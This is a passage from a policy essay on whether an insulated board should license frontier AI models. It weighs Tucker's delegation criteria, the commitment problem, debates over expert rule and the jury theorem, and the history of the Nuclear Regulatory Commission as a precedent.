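4. Transparency: legislators get enough information to judge both the agency and its design. The agency publishes research and data that let outsiders check its forecasts, and exposes international plans to debate at home.
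5. Emergencies: the law explains in advance what happens when a disaster takes the agency to the edge of its powers. The agency consults elected politicians before using a power in a way nobody foresaw, only they can extend its powers, and nobody can suspend its independence informally.

Tucker sets four further constraints for an agency with several missions. First, the missions must be closely connected, each must meet the delegation criteria, and combining them must bring materially better results. Second, each mission needs its own goals and limits. Third, each mission needs its own committee. Most of its members must serve on no other committee, and every committee must know what the others are discussing and doing. Fourth, the agency's leaders should show self-restraint by staying out of political debates beyond their job.

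A carefully drafted statute could make the licensing board satisfy most of the design precepts. The delegation criteria are harder to meet because several depend on facts about AI and public opinion that no statute can change.

### The commitment problem

Tucker's third criterion comes from economics. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can be worse off for being free to change its mind, and the usual example is inflation. Suppose society's loss is

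L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

where π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, k is the level of output the government would like, and λ is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. Output rises only if inflation is higher than people expected:

y = π − πᵉ

Firms and workers agree wages first, based on their expected inflation πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation. With πᵉ already fixed, its loss is smallest when

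π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0

But firms and workers can work this out too, so they expect exactly the inflation they will get. Putting πᵉ = π into the equation gives

π = λk

If λ is 0.5 and k is 4, inflation is 2. Output is no higher than normal, because people expected that inflation, and the loss is 6. With zero inflation, output would have been the same and the loss only 4. But people would not believe a government that promised zero inflation, because if they did, it could raise inflation to 1.33, push output above normal and cut the loss to about 2.67.

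Delegation helps if the official in charge cares less about output than society does. An official with a λ of 0.1 chooses inflation of 0.4, and society's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls to 4.08. Alesina and Tabellini credit this argument to Kenneth Rogoff, who made it in 1985. In this simple version, the best official would ignore output. But in an economy that suffers unexpected shocks, that official would do nothing about a slump, so one who gives output some weight is usually better.

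### Whether AI has the same structure

Suppose a government promises to halt any model that fails a danger test. Developers who believe the promise will spend more on safeguards. But if a model narrowly fails after its developer has spent billions, while customers are waiting and a foreign rival is close behind, the government gains by allowing its release. Developers who expect this will spend less on safeguards, so more models will fail. A board that cared less about the launch would be more likely to keep the promise, giving developers a reason to spend more on safeguards.

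The story is plausible, but AI differs from inflation in an important way. Expected inflation brings no extra output, so a strict central banker does society no harm in the simple model. A useful AI model still helps chemists even if everyone expected its release. In the extreme case where expectations make no difference, output is y = π. Society's best choice of π is then 1.33, which the government would also choose by itself. Delegating the decision to the official with a λ of 0.1 would raise the loss from 2.67 to 3.37. AI probably lies between these cases, since the promise affects how developers behave but the benefits of release are real. A strict board would therefore impose a loss on society that a strict central banker in the model does not.

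The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. According to Lawfare, 80% of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, but there is no consensus on how. When the White House restricted new AI models in June 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported swift opposition. Most people want safety, but a board would have to decide every time how much delay they would accept for a given gain in safety.

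The board would also lack a public measure of success comparable to the inflation rate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies the commitment argument to an AI regulator, and requires an estimate of risk that the public can observe. Disasters are too rare to provide one. A careful board that approves ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, has a 90% chance of avoiding one. A reckless board that approves ten with a 5% chance each still has a 60% chance. Test scores and near misses would give more information, but some would have to stay secret.

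Bank supervision has the same difficulty. Supervisors say they cannot publish the true condition of a bank, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values, although he supports independence for interest-rate decisions. The licensing board would resemble a bank supervisor more than a committee that sets interest rates.

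Finally, the argument assumes that politicians are tempted to be too lenient, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed at best. Without an insulated board, the administration blocked Anthropic's two models. It also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Tucker quotes a similar doubt about central banks from the economist Larry Summers, who argued in 2017 that the case for their independence is weaker when inflation is too low. If politicians are already too strict, a board chosen for its strictness would make the problem worse.

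Those months do show a different commitment problem. The executive order of 2 June gave the government no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out. The government blocked Anthropic's models anyway, so developers could reasonably conclude that they couldn't rely on any published policy when making plans. A clear statute could fix that without an insulated board.

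### Six decisions

Tucker wrote about central banks and regulators and did not apply his criteria to AI. The results in the table depend on how one reads the criteria and on the assumption that Congress wants an independent body.

| Decision | Reason to delegate it | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Politicians may bury awkward findings | Tests can miss dangers | Passes |
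| Setting a danger threshold | Politicians may loosen it for a popular launch | Acceptable risk is a value choice | Disputed |
| Halting a training run | Pressure to continue grows as money is spent | Heavy cost to one company, and possibly to national security | Disputed |
| Deciding who gets access | Politicians may favour their friends | It creates winners and can shift political power | Fails, except for routine security checks |
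| Sharing the gains | Politicians may favour their own voters | It is redistribution | Fails |
| Authorising military use | One leader may misuse the system | It involves values, political power and secrecy | Fails |

**Testing** meets the standard for delegation most easily because its goal is to report what a model can do, and outside experts can often repeat the work. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. A body that only carried out those assessments would not give anyone orders, so it hardly needs to meet so demanding a standard. The best reason to protect its independence is that officials can stop publication, as they reportedly did with the federal testing centre's reviews.

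The commitment argument is strongest for **halting a training run**, because the pressure to continue grows every week with the developer's spending. This is also the decision where a mistake by the board could do the most harm. Tucker would forbid ruinous fines, and a long halt could cost a company as much as such a fine. Short halts with a quick review would be easier to defend. A halt might also let a foreign rival catch up, and the board has no special claim to weigh that risk.

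Majone describes a German procedure that could help. When the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who may approve it for the sake of the wider economy. The minister must first weigh the office's findings and get the opinion of a second independent body. Because the interference is public, ministers seldom overrule the office. Majone argues that overruling an agency should be neither too easy nor too difficult. A president could similarly be allowed to overrule the AGI authority and let a training run continue if he published his reasons, although after *Slaughter* he could probably just dismiss the board instead.

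AI companies decided who had **access** to their latest models until the summer of 2026. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun deciding which companies and other organisations could use them, though a White House official denied that it approves releases. If a government is to make that choice, Tucker's criteria favour giving it to elected politicians, because early access can give one bank or political campaign an advantage over its rivals. Politicians may still choose unfairly or fail to explain their decisions. Congress could write the eligibility rules and have a board check applicants against them, which would give both less room for favouritism.

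**Sharing the gains**, through taxes or payments to people who lose their jobs, is the clearest case of a decision that elected governments may not delegate. Tucker names tax and social security among the decisions an independent agency must not make. An official could still apply a formula that legislators had written, much as the Indian commission does.

Decisions about **military use** are unsuitable for delegation for several reasons, and the usual precedent for unelected power does not support delegating them. Tucker counts the armed forces, along with judges and central bankers, as a pillar of unelected power, but he notes that generals lack central bankers' job security. Board members with ten-year terms would be harder to remove than the officers whose weapons they controlled.

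The licensing board could limit itself to the first three decisions. The custodian board would have to decide every working day who gets access to its system, so it fails Tucker's test unless elected politicians make most of those choices.

### Value choices inside a technical threshold

Setting a danger threshold requires a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A strict threshold catches 9 of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 30 safe ones, while a looser threshold catches 6 and wrongly blocks 5. Engineers can estimate these numbers, but whether stopping three more dangerous models is worth blocking 25 more safe ones depends on how much people value safety, medicine, profit and the freedom to publish software.

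If the board sets the pass mark, it makes that choice for everyone. Critics can fairly say that calling the decision technical hides it from voters. On this reading, letting the board set the pass mark fails Tucker's fifth criterion.

The usual reply is that legislators can decide how much risk is acceptable and leave only the application to the board. Britain does this with inflation, where politicians choose the target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Tucker proposes the same for financial stability, with politicians deciding how severe a shock the system must be able to survive. In the example, Congress could declare that missing one dangerous model is as bad as blocking ten safe ones. The strict mark would then score 40 (one miss and 30 wrongly blocked) and the looser one 45 (four misses and five wrongly blocked), so the board would have to use the strict mark,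 which has the lower score. If Congress chose five instead of ten, the scores would be 35 and 25, and the board would have to use the looser mark. In both cases, voters would know that Congress had decided how to weigh the two kinds of error.

This answers the objection in principle, and it is the best argument for letting a board handle thresholds. But nobody has a reliable count of how many frontier models are dangerous, so in practice a board that disliked Congress's number could get the pass mark it wanted by adjusting its estimate. That would be harder if the board published its estimates and reasoning and rival experts checked them.

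Congress would also have to set a number for the acceptable chance of disaster, and it has often avoided setting numbers. Tucker points out that Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", and told the communications regulator to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". Legislators have a motive to be vague, because they would have to defend their number after a disaster. If Congress gave the licensing board a similarly vague standard, the board's seven unelected members would decide how much danger the country accepts.

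## Expertise as a claim to rule

One defence of letting seven board members decide how much danger the country accepts is that they understand frontier AI and most voters do not. Taken far enough, this becomes an argument for epistocracy, which is rule by those who know most in place of rule by equal votes. The argument has three steps:

1. Some people know more than others about what the government should do.
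2. Their knowledge leads them to better decisions.
3. Because they decide better, they have a right to decide for everyone.

Justice Gorsuch describes scholars who wanted experts to govern free of political control. Their argument depended on three claims: that some people know more than others, that this knowledge leads to better decisions, and that deciding well gives someone a right to rule. Few critics deny the first. They doubt the second when the danger is unprecedented, or they deny the third.

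### Brennan's competence principle

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that it would be wrong to enforce a conviction by a jury that ignored the trial, or by one that convicted a man for being a Muslim, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if they decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Elections have such effects, so he would let adults vote only if they could show basic political competence, perhaps in an exam.

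The principle applies to officials as well as voters, and to each decision separately. A jury that has decided many cases well still has no right to convict the next defendant carelessly, and the licensing board could not excuse a careless refusal by citing its members' doctorates.

The principle also gives the board less support than it seems to. Brennan argues that incompetent people should not hold power, and he leaves open whether experts should. If nobody can yet reliably tell a dangerous frontier model from a safe one, his principle counts against giving power to the board as well as to the voters.

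### When delegation becomes epistocracy

A government that hands a decision to experts is not an epistocracy if elected politicians can take the decision back. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends a system in which expert institutions have the authority to issue binding orders within their field because of what they know. She accepts that American independent agencies arguably fall short, since their authority comes from the president and Congress, who could have given the same powers to a think tank owned by a congressman's family. To make the federal disaster agency epistocratic, she would have specialists judge who is qualified to run it, and its powers would start when the National Weather Service found an emergency, without a politician having to declare one.

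The licensing board described so far holds delegated power, since elected politicians choose its members and Congress can repeal its statute. It would move towards epistocracy if the members chose their own successors, and further if Congress could no longer reverse their decisions by ordinary law. The last step would be to claim that people must obey the board because its members know best, whether or not Congress had authorised them.

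A board could also drift in that direction without any change in the law. If legislators never understood its evidence well enough to risk overruling it, they would keep the legal power to do so but have little practical ability to use it.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that well-designed representative democracies can put an especially competent group of citizens in charge, and that this form of epistocracy escapes the standard objections. If they are right, supporters of the board have to compare its seven specialists with several hundred elected politicians who can hire specialists of their own, rather than with the average voter. The board's advantage over those politicians is much smaller.

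### Being right and being in charge

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its power needs another justification. Estlund thinks this justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who believe their race should rule others, but includes reasonable people who are mistaken. On this view, Catholic doctrine cannot justify coercing atheists, even if the pope knows God's will.

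Reasonable people may disagree about whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible or grave, and either side could object to a board whose members all came from the other. Both could also suspect that people who have spent their careers on AI share some bias that no test of competence would detect.

Brennan accepts the acceptability requirement and concedes that restricting the vote seems to violate it. He replies that letting incompetent people rule is a worse injustice and that epistocracy would probably produce better results, though he admits nobody knows for sure.

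The licensing board can reply more simply that Congress gave it authority. Estlund's own theory supports this reply. He thinks a properly conducted jury trial binds people even when the verdict is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and are acceptable to all qualified points of view. He says the same of democratic lawmaking, so a statute that created the board would have authority even if it were unwise. His objection therefore has little force against a board whose powers Congress can withdraw, but it is much stronger against anyone who argues that Congress should not be able to withdraw them because the members are experts.

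*Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar result without the acceptability requirement. It holds that the only plausible reason to obey an expert is that she makes up for one's own unreliability, and that this reason fails if obeying her raises much the same problem. Senators who cannot tell whether a model is safe will also struggle to tell which of two researchers who disagree they should confirm.

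### Deferring to people with unknown values

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to "blind deference". In her political sense of the term, a citizen defers blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. Lafont does not object to delegation or expect citizens to master technical questions.

Lafont argues that the power to revoke a delegation is not enough to make it democratic. If it were, people who authorised a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. The licensing board could therefore fail her test even if it is not an epistocracy.

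*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* replies that deferring to technical experts is not blind, because people can give reasons for it, such as the experts' greater knowledge. That is a good reason to trust experts' measurements, but Lafont distinguishes reasons to think someone will be correct from reasons to think she shares one's aims. A voter whose child has a rare disease may trust the board to measure the risk of a cyberattack accurately and still not know how much its members care about getting new drugs sooner.

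She would have some idea if Congress had set how many safe models the board may block to stop one dangerous one. Her reason to defer would then come more from her influence on Congress than from the board members' expertise. Lafont would probably ask for more, since she thinks those who impose a policy must justify it to everyone who has to obey it, including people they consider plainly wrong.

### The jury theorem

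The idea that better-informed people decide better has a mathematical rival, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For seven experts who are each right 80% of the time, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 11.5%, 27.5%, 36.7% and 21.0%. These add up to about 97%.

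| Group | Each member is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 experts | 80% | 97% |
| 101 voters | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 voters | 55% | over 99% |
| 1,001 voters | 45% | under 1% |

About 330 voters who are each right 55% of the time would match the seven experts, so a large electorate can outperform a small board without knowing much. But if each voter is slightly worse than a coin flip, a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Estlund thinks this can easily happen when people share a prejudice, and he does not base his case for democracy on the theorem. He also overstates how reliable majorities are when voters are only slightly better than chance. He treats 1,000 people at 51% as almost certain to get the right answer, but the chance that more than half of them do is only about 73%.

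Experts' judgments may not be independent either. The board's members might have trained in the same few departments, worked for the same few companies and read the same test reports. Suppose each of the seven members is right 80% of the time overall, but they all rely on one safety test that misleads all of them in 15% of cases. The majority is then right about 85% of the time, instead of the 97% it would reach if their errors were independent, and adding 100 more experts who use the same test would not help.

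A unanimous vote would not reveal the problem either. Seven independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong about once in 78,000 decisions, while the seven who share a test would all be wrong about once in seven.

Large language models show how much agreement a shared source can produce. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent, because they probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. A board that consulted several models might overestimate how many independent opinions it had received.

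The 80% in the example is also invented. Measuring an expert's accuracy requires comparing many of her past judgements with what happened. This is possible for weather forecasts and many medical diagnoses, but no AI catastrophe of the kind the board would exist to prevent has occurred. Without a value for p, the theorem cannot show whether seven experts would judge that risk better than 1,001 voters, or even better than chance.

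### Landemore's case for diverse groups

Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that a group's success depends on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how its members see a problem and predict results, as well as on how able they are. She relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Where people merely pool predictions, ability and diversity count equally:

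squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their predictions

Suppose 10 of the next 100 frontier models will be dangerous. Three forecasters with similar training predict 15, 16 and 17, while three who each use a different method predict 4, 10 and 19. The similar forecasters are slightly more accurate individually, with an average squared error of 36.7 against 39. But their average prediction is 16, which is six too high, while the diverse group's is 11, which is one too high.

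Landemore makes the stronger claim that diversity matters more than ability when people can discuss a problem and discard bad answers. She concludes that including more people usually improves decisions, because it usually brings in more ways of thinking. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) criticises her heavy reliance on Hong and Page, whose support for the stronger claim comes largely from computer experiments far removed from real politics. Landemore concedes that diversity does not correct a bias that all members of a group share, and she assumes that voters are at least minimally informed.

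Her argument is more useful as advice on appointing the licensing board than as an objection to it. A president could choose a security engineer, a hospital administrator and a labour economist as well as machine-learning researchers. The members would then be less likely to make the same mistake, though the board would be no more democratic.

### How far AI experts disagree

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey that Kauk compared with language models' answers, 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A president could therefore fill all seven board seats with well-qualified people who consider the danger negligible, or with equally qualified people who think it more likely than not, and that choice would settle much of the policy before the board met.

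In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments took no further precautions. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with weapons, the average was 21.5%, falling to 12% with pragmatic precautions.

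The experts disagreed in ways these averages don't show. When each expert listed the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than about 27% of the lists. Letting experts see each other's reasons clears up misunderstandings but makes their final answers less independent, so the jury theorem is no reason to give their agreement extra weight.

Experts have a mixed record of forecasting nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, specialists in the subjects did about as well as "superforecasters", people with a strong general forecasting record. Yet Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates of existential risk differ by roughly a factor of ten. Their short-term records therefore give little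 reason to prefer either group's estimate.

Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts still fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that leaders of AI laboratories were warning about. A board of laboratory leaders might therefore prepare for superintelligence much sooner than a board drawn from the panel.

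### What experts can settle

Experts are most reliable when they report what a system can do. They can test whether a model finds flaws in hospital software, how often its safeguards fail, and whether a change to the model helped. When other teams repeat the tests, a layperson can see whether the results agree. Voters have no comparable way to answer these questions, so it makes sense to defer to the people who did the testing.

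No test shows which risks are worth taking, or who should bear them. Saeri and colleagues had to decide how to compare different harms in order to run their survey. Their scale put a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy in the same top category. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Technical knowledge does not determine how to weigh these harms against each other. The experts they surveyed also judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to the risks, and those people would have no seats on a board of specialists.

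Jeffrey mentions a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that citizens should choose society's aims and experts should choose the means. This division is hard to maintain in practice, because each way of making a model safer burdens different people. Identity checks burden users who need anonymity, and a six-month delay burdens patients. Jeffrey suggests that expert bodies should issue orders that leave people several workable options. The licensing board could certify that either measure would make a model safe enough, and let Congress choose between them.

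A citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and deliberate, could also make that choice. A Democracy Journal review of Landemore's recent book on government by such assemblies describes participants who listen to experts without deferring to them. They receive payment, lodging and child care so that they can attend. The reviewer finds her accounts largely but not entirely encouraging.

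The effect of an assembly on AI would depend on its powers. In *Politics Without Politicians*, a DemNext interview, Landemore warns that purely advisory assemblies are weak, easy to capture and liable to give people only the illusion of power. But an assembly with binding powers would raise Lafont's objection again, since voters who were not selected would have no particular reason to expect its majority to share their values. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring itself to vote publicly on the assembly's recommendation before the board applied any new danger threshold.

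## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent

The United States already has a board that licenses a dangerous technology. The five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse to let a company build or run a civilian reactor, and by statute a president may dismiss them only for cause. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

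### One agency with two jobs

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. The AEC then had to continue its weapons work, encourage commercial reactors, and protect the public from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010) concludes that a single agency could not do these jobs together. Walker and Wellock wrote as the NRC's own historians, but the AEC's conduct supports their conclusion.

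In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit in August by three votes to one. One of the three said waiting for assurance on safety "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and offered it only in confidence to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency.

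The committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. In 1957 Congress passed a law that made the expert panel a permanent statutory body, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because the same law gave reactor owners $500 million of government insurance.

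By 1971 the AEC had lost much of the public's confidence, after disputes over radiation limits and warm water discharged into rivers, and a court ruling that it had made "a mockery" of environmental law. One critic compared its double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Supporters of nuclear power were unhappy too. After the Arab oil embargo, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would license plants faster. According to the NRC's *Our History*, both camps agreed that the two roles belonged in separate agencies, though they presumably expected different things from the new regulator.

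President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The act assigned weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the NRC took over licensing. The research agency's budget was about 30 times the regulator's, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974).

### How Congress designed the NRC

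Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the NRC's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each summer, so a new president can normally appoint a majority in about two and a half years. The president can remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds that once protected FTC commissioners, but can make a different member chairman at any time. Because the chairman supervises the staff and spending, presidents have always had some influence over the agency without dismissing anyone.

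The companies that the NRC regulates pay most of its budget through fees, although Congress still sets the total. An AI regulator could copy this, but with only a few frontier developers to charge, it might depend on one or two of them for much of its income.

The AEC's commissioners already had the same protection from removal as the NRC's, but Congress changed the agency's purpose in 1974. If reactor regulation improved afterwards, that is better evidence for separating safety from promotion than for insulating regulators from the president.

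### Davis-Besse

Critics who think the NRC is too close to the industry usually cite Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants at high risk of cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel to inspect them by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to keep the plant running until the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, but accepted a shutdown on 16 February instead. In March, as CBS News recounted, inspectors found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the vessel's six-inch steel lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

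The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, and that it seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the chairman replied that all the relevant experts had thought a short delay safe, that the cracks were no worse than they had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. But he admitted that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner.

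The admission was more serious than he made it sound. Engineers hired by the GAO found that the NRC's reasons "lacked credibility", and that the NRC had documented its decision so poorly that they could not judge whether it had been reasonable. Two years after the discovery, the GAO criticized the NRC for still having no plans to improve how it decides whether to shut down a plant. The NRC later said its reforms included better training in spotting corrosion.

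The NRC was too easily reassured in this case, but the industry did not necessarily control it. The inspector general noted that reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the NRC's official goals, so the staff who considered the owner's costs were partly doing as they had been told. He did not mention pressure from the White House in any of his five findings, so more or less insulation from the White House probably would not have changed the decision.

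### Why so few new reactors

Other critics think the NRC has been too strict. In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the White House says that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were eventually completed. It complains that the NRC has authorised only a fraction of that number since.

The dates do not fit the accusation well. The NRC opened in January 1975, so it issued some of the permits from the productive years itself. By 1986 utilities had gone eight years without ordering a plant and were cancelling earlier orders, so the NRC had no new applications to approve. It gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980, most of them begun in the 1970s. Still, Walker and Wellock think the complexity of licensing strongly deterred utilities, so the NRC probably deserves some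 of the blame.

Elected politicians sometimes obstructed nuclear plants. New York refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to operate it, although the NRC had granted a low-power licence. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept an evacuation plan written by the owner, and then licensed Seabrook over the objections of the governor of Massachusetts. People who worry about unelected regulators might be more troubled by the NRC overriding an elected governor than by the delays.

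### Safety and independence

The NRC's defenders can point out that no American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. About half the core melted in that accident, but less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident.

The NRC's safety record is hard to attribute to its independence. Three Mile Island happened four years after the agency became independent. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. The accident prompted the NRC to tighten operator training, create an office to study such reports, and station at least two inspectors at every site. Plant owners had their own reasons to accept these reforms, because another meltdown might have ended the industry. The AEC's record is no worse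 by this crude measure, since it also had one partial meltdown at a licensed power reactor, on Lake Erie in 1966.

At most, the history supports the narrower claim that after 1974 the people with the final say on safety were no longer also responsible for promoting reactors. Under the AEC, commissioners who wanted more reactors could overrule the safety staff, as they overruled their expert panel in 1956.

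### The NRC since 2024

Congress began to change that with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Elected legislators thus changed an insulated agency's goals without firing anyone.

President Trump's order of May 2025 went much further. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the NRC must revise all its regulations within 18 months and balance safety against the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy. It must also decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. The order itself, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gives the agency one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running, and tells it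 to cut staff.

Three weeks later, on 13 June, President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported that the email gave no reason, and that a White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson was a Democrat whom Trump had first nominated, and his term ran to 2029, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that he was the first commissioner any president had fired.

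Safety campaigners objected, and so did the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors. The society warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay the expansion of nuclear power.

Trump dismissed Hanson a year before *Trump v. Slaughter*, when the law still appeared to forbid it. After the ruling, a court is very unlikely to protect the remaining commissioners from dismissal. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to come under presidential control.

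The commission has kept to the president's programme since then. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page licensing proposal in early July. In September the NRC proposed a broader revision that would also cover existing plants, described in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants use data from reactors that the energy and war departments have tested, though applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) that the rule "delivers the EO 14300 vision".

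In November the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC had set aside in 1956, would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The narrower focus may be a sensible use of the experts' time, but it also means they will check fewer applications.

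Fear of dismissal is only one possible explanation. Congress had already asked for faster licensing, and the commissioners may agree with the president. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find efficiency gains from the current reforms but warn that badly targeted changes could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence.

### Reactors and frontier models

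AI regulation today resembles nuclear regulation under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1956 more than under the present NRC, because its safety standards are immature. The AEC had to judge each reactor separately, and the chairman of its expert panel told Congress that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". But the AEC could at least measure radiation and limit the dose, while frontier AI has no comparable unit for measuring danger.

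The second difference is **visibility**. A reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, so the NRC can post inspectors there. A regulator could do the same at a large data centre during training. After training, the model is a set of files. If someone steals or publishes them, an order to shut the model down may achieve nothing.

Frontier AI would also have far fewer licensees than nuclear power. That would make inspection cheaper, but the NRC learned a good deal by comparing faults across dozens of plants, and an AI board would have only a few developers to compare. Refusing a license to one of them would be a much bigger political event than refusing one to a utility.

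AI changes too quickly for its regulator to copy the NRC's procedures. In the early 1970s the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling systems lasted 135 days, spread over a year and a half. Trump's order allows 18 months for a reactor licence, but even that would be far too long for an AI model, because its developer might have replaced it by then.

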